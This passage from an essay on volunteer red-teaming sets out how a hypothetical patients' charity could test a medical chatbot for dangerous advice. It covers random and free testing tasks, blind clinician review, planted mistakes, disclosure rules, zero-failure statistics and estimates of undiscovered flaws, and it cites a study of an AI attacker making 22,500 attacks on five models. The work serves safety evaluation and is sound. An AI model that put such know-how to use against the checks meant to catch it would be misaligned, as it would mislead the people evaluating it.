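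The form directs people with reports of child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities rather than accepting the reports, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. Volunteer groups need a similar rule, since a tester who saves every image as evidence could break the law.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that pooling reports would create a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a public database that receives them could still become a target. Sending one report to a dozen recipients could also multiply AI-written reports like those that overwhelmed curl. Security researchers have tried early versions of the form and suggested improvements, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster triage.

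### Three hundred volunteers and a medical chatbot

Suppose a patients' charity wants to know how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice and what kinds of mistakes it makes. It recruits 300 volunteers. One hundred are nurses, doctors or pharmacists, and the rest are patients, carers and speakers of languages common among the chatbot's users.

Before testing starts, the charity, some patients and, if it is willing, the company agree on what counts as a dangerous answer. They might choose any answer that could plausibly lead to death, a hospital stay or lasting injury if followed. They write down some borderline cases, as the Singapore organisers did, and decide what failure rate would be too high. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the result.

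Each volunteer gets ten assigned questions, for a total of 3,000. The charity draws them at random from a telephone health line's records, after removing anything that could identify a caller. Volunteers copy each question exactly and start a new conversation for each one. At six minutes a question, this takes each volunteer an hour. The results will describe the chatbot's answers to questions like those on the health line, which may differ from what the chatbot's own users ask.

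Volunteers then spend their remaining time on free tasks, testing whatever worries them. In Chicago, people reading complaints against the police noticed how many were about officers failing to respond to reports of missing persons. According to HRDAG, this led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize. Assigned tasks make sure somebody covers the dull subjects, and free tasks can reveal problems the organisers never considered.

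The wording of the instructions may affect what volunteers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that gave examples of harm also produced more, while those that defined the harm produced fewer. People may react differently from an AI attacker, but the charity could reasonably give testers examples and keep the detailed definition mainly for the people judging the answers. It should also publish its instructions, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether volunteers failed to find a problem or were never asked to look for it.

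The charity's website saves every conversation, including the good ones, with the date, the settings and, if the company discloses it, the exact model version. Four people who work on responsible AI at companies told Park and colleagues in interviews that they wanted to know what testers had covered and whether an attack still worked after a fix. Saved conversations help with both. Volunteers should not type in their own medical histories, because other people will read what they write.

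To detect changes to the model, the charity uses software to send the chatbot the same 50 questions every day. It also asks volunteers whether anything seemed different, because *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* notes that debriefing participants can reveal changes to a system during a study. If the model changes, the charity reports the results from before and after separately.

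### Checking the checkers

Two clinicians judge each assigned answer without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which volunteer asked the question. That makes 6,000 judgements, or 60 for each of the 100 clinicians, which takes each person three hours at three minutes per judgement. A paid panel decides the cases where the two clinicians disagree. For reports from the free tasks, a patient who knows the condition also reads the conversation, because a clinician may not notice advice that is correct but impossible to follow.

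If both clinicians miss the same mistake, this procedure won't reveal it. The charity therefore asks a pharmacist to add a dangerous mistake to each of another 60 answers, and mixes those answers in with the unaltered ones. If at least one clinician catches the mistake in 48 of the 60, the procedure detects about 80% of mistakes like these. The rate for real mistakes could be lower, because the pharmacist can only add mistakes that a pharmacist would think of.

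The charity must tell the clinicians that some answers contain planted mistakes, but not which ones. Linux's maintainers were angry when they were tested in secret. Red-teamers can already feel that they, not the AI, are being tested, according to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). Publishing only the group's overall detection rate would help avoid making that feeling worse.

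The unpaid tasks also create triage work. If each of the 300 volunteers sends in two reports and each report takes half an hour to assess, triage takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks for one full-time person. Volunteers with jobs and families shouldn't have to do this work, so the charity pays for it, ideally with money that does not come from the chatbot's maker. Each report must state how many times the volunteer tried a question and how many answers were bad, so that the triage staff can repeat the test a sensible number of times.

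The charity announces its disclosure rule in advance. Singh and colleagues suggest handling dangerous AI flaws like software security flaws, with private reports first and publication later. This suits wrong medical advice less well, because telling the public that the chatbot gets a child's paracetamol dose wrong helps parents without helping attackers. The charity could hold back hacking methods for 90 days but warn the public about dangerous advice as soon as it has confirmed it. The company may comment but cannot delay publication. Volunteers would also want a safe harbour before they begin.

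If the triage staff reject a report, the person who sent it gets a reason and can appeal to two people who did not handle it. The company can appeal against a confirmed flaw in the same way. The charity publishes how many appeals succeed and who made them. If newcomers won half their appeals, the triage staff would evidently be rejecting too many good reports.

Volunteers will also want to know what happened to their findings. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told the outside red-teamers they hired what they had fixed. Fixing a model is less certain than fixing ordinary software, because a change that corrects the answer to one question may not correct the answer to a slightly different one. The charity should therefore repeat the failed questions three months later, along with new versions of them.

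### When nobody finds a failure

Suppose the clinicians find no dangerous answers to the 3,000 assigned questions. That does not mean the chatbot never gives one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

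The charity can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would find no failures. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

The limit is higher if some of the assumptions fail:

| What went wrong | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
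| Clinicians catch only 80% of dangerous answers | 0.125% |
| The company changed the model halfway through | 0.2% for each version |
| Volunteers asked 300 questions ten times each, and each always got the same answer | 1% |

The last case is easy to overlook because 3,000 answers sounds like a lot. If repeating a question adds no information, the charity has run only 300 trials.

Readers need to know the number of trials to interpret a score of zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an example in which no failures in 20 cases leave an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate such a limit if a company reports "0%" without stating the number of trials. The company may also have rounded a small failure rate down to zero.

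In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defends clean results against people who consider safety tests almost worthless. Seeing no failures in 299 suitable trials is enough to put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. Kaur adds that when harm is fairly common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In Kaur's example, testers run 520 prompts to decide whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. A rate of 1% should produce about five failures, so seeing none strongly favours the lower rate. The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because seeing just one failure would also favour the lower rate.

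Random testing cannot rule out very rare harms. To put an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate of harm, the charity would need about 300,000 trials, or 1,000 per volunteer. Kaur suggests that skilled attackers can provide strong evidence with much less testing. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model failed 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%.

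But nobody knows these percentages for a group of volunteers. The group could estimate them by attacking models with known weaknesses, but its success rate might not apply to a new model. Practitioners also tend to treat searching for failures and measuring safety as separate jobs. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," one told Singh and colleagues.

### How many flaws are left?

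The free tasks cannot provide a failure rate, but they can give a rough idea of how many flaws the volunteers have missed. The charity divides the volunteers into two teams that cannot see each other's reports. Suppose Team A finds 40 different flaws and Team B finds 30, including 12 that Team A also found.

Team B found 12 of Team A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If Team B also found 30% of all the flaws that exist, its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, so the total is

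40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Because only 12 flaws were found by both teams, the estimate could be off by roughly 30 in either direction through chance alone.

The estimate also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 200 flaws, 40 of them easy and 160 hard:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
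|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Team A finds | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Team B finds | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Both would find, on average | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The teams would get the same numbers as before and estimate 100 flaws, half the true total. Both teams would mostly have found the easy flaws, so their overlap would make the search look more complete than it was. If both relied on the same AI tool for ideas, the estimate would probably be too low for the same reason.

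The estimate can also be too high. If Team A tested questions about children and Team B tested questions about heart disease, they would find few of the same flaws even if each had found nearly every flaw in its own subject. Both teams must therefore search the same subjects, and the triage staff need a consistent rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares ways to limit the chance that the next conversation will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. One of them uses the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once in answers to random questions. If five kinds of dangerous mistake each appeared once in 3,000 such answers, the chance that the next answer contains a new kind is roughly 5/3,000, or 0.17%. Failures that keep recurring suggest that testers have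 already seen most of the common kinds.

### Which safeguards have worked before?

Organisers have used some of these safeguards in AI testing, and other volunteer communities have used several more. Few people have compared results with and without them.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of danger | Testers and judges count different things | Used in Singapore, with no comparison group |
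| Random assigned questions | People mistake striking examples for typical ones | Sound statistics, but real questions are hard to get |
| Free tasks | Organisers overlook a kind of harm | Widely used, though nobody has tested the best mix with assigned tasks |
| Saved conversations | Nobody can reproduce a report, or testers leave out good answers | Used at DEF CON in 2024, where checks exposed unsupported reports |
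| Blind second checks | Judges copy one another | Tested on galaxies and wildlife photographs |
| Planted mistakes | Judges miss things without knowing it | Tried on eBird and Linux, only proposed here |
| Separate teams | Nobody knows how much remains to be found | Only proposed here |
| Paid triage | Reports pile up and volunteers burn out | Paid developers helped OpenSSL, but the effect on AI testing is unknown |
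| Disclosure rule | A company buries findings, or attackers exploit them | Common in software security, less settled for AI |
| Appeals | A clique or a hasty checker rejects good reports | Bird records committees reopen cases, only proposed here |
| Shared report form | Reports omit details or reach only one company | FLARE-AI exists, but its effect is unmeasured |

A group of 30 people could not do all this. If each person asked ten questions, the group would have only 300 trials, enough to set an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate if no failures appeared, and triage would take up much of its time. It would do better to search one subject thoroughly, save every conversation and have a second person check each report. Larger groups could estimate how often failures happen.

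A larger group could test some of the safeguards while using them. The charity could randomly choose 150 volunteers to do only free tasks and give the others a mixture, then compare how many serious flaws each half found per hour and how many subjects they covered. The planted mistakes would also show how much the second clinician adds. If the first clinician caught 45 of the 60 and the second raised the total only to 48, it might be better to use those 3,000 extra judgements on new questions.
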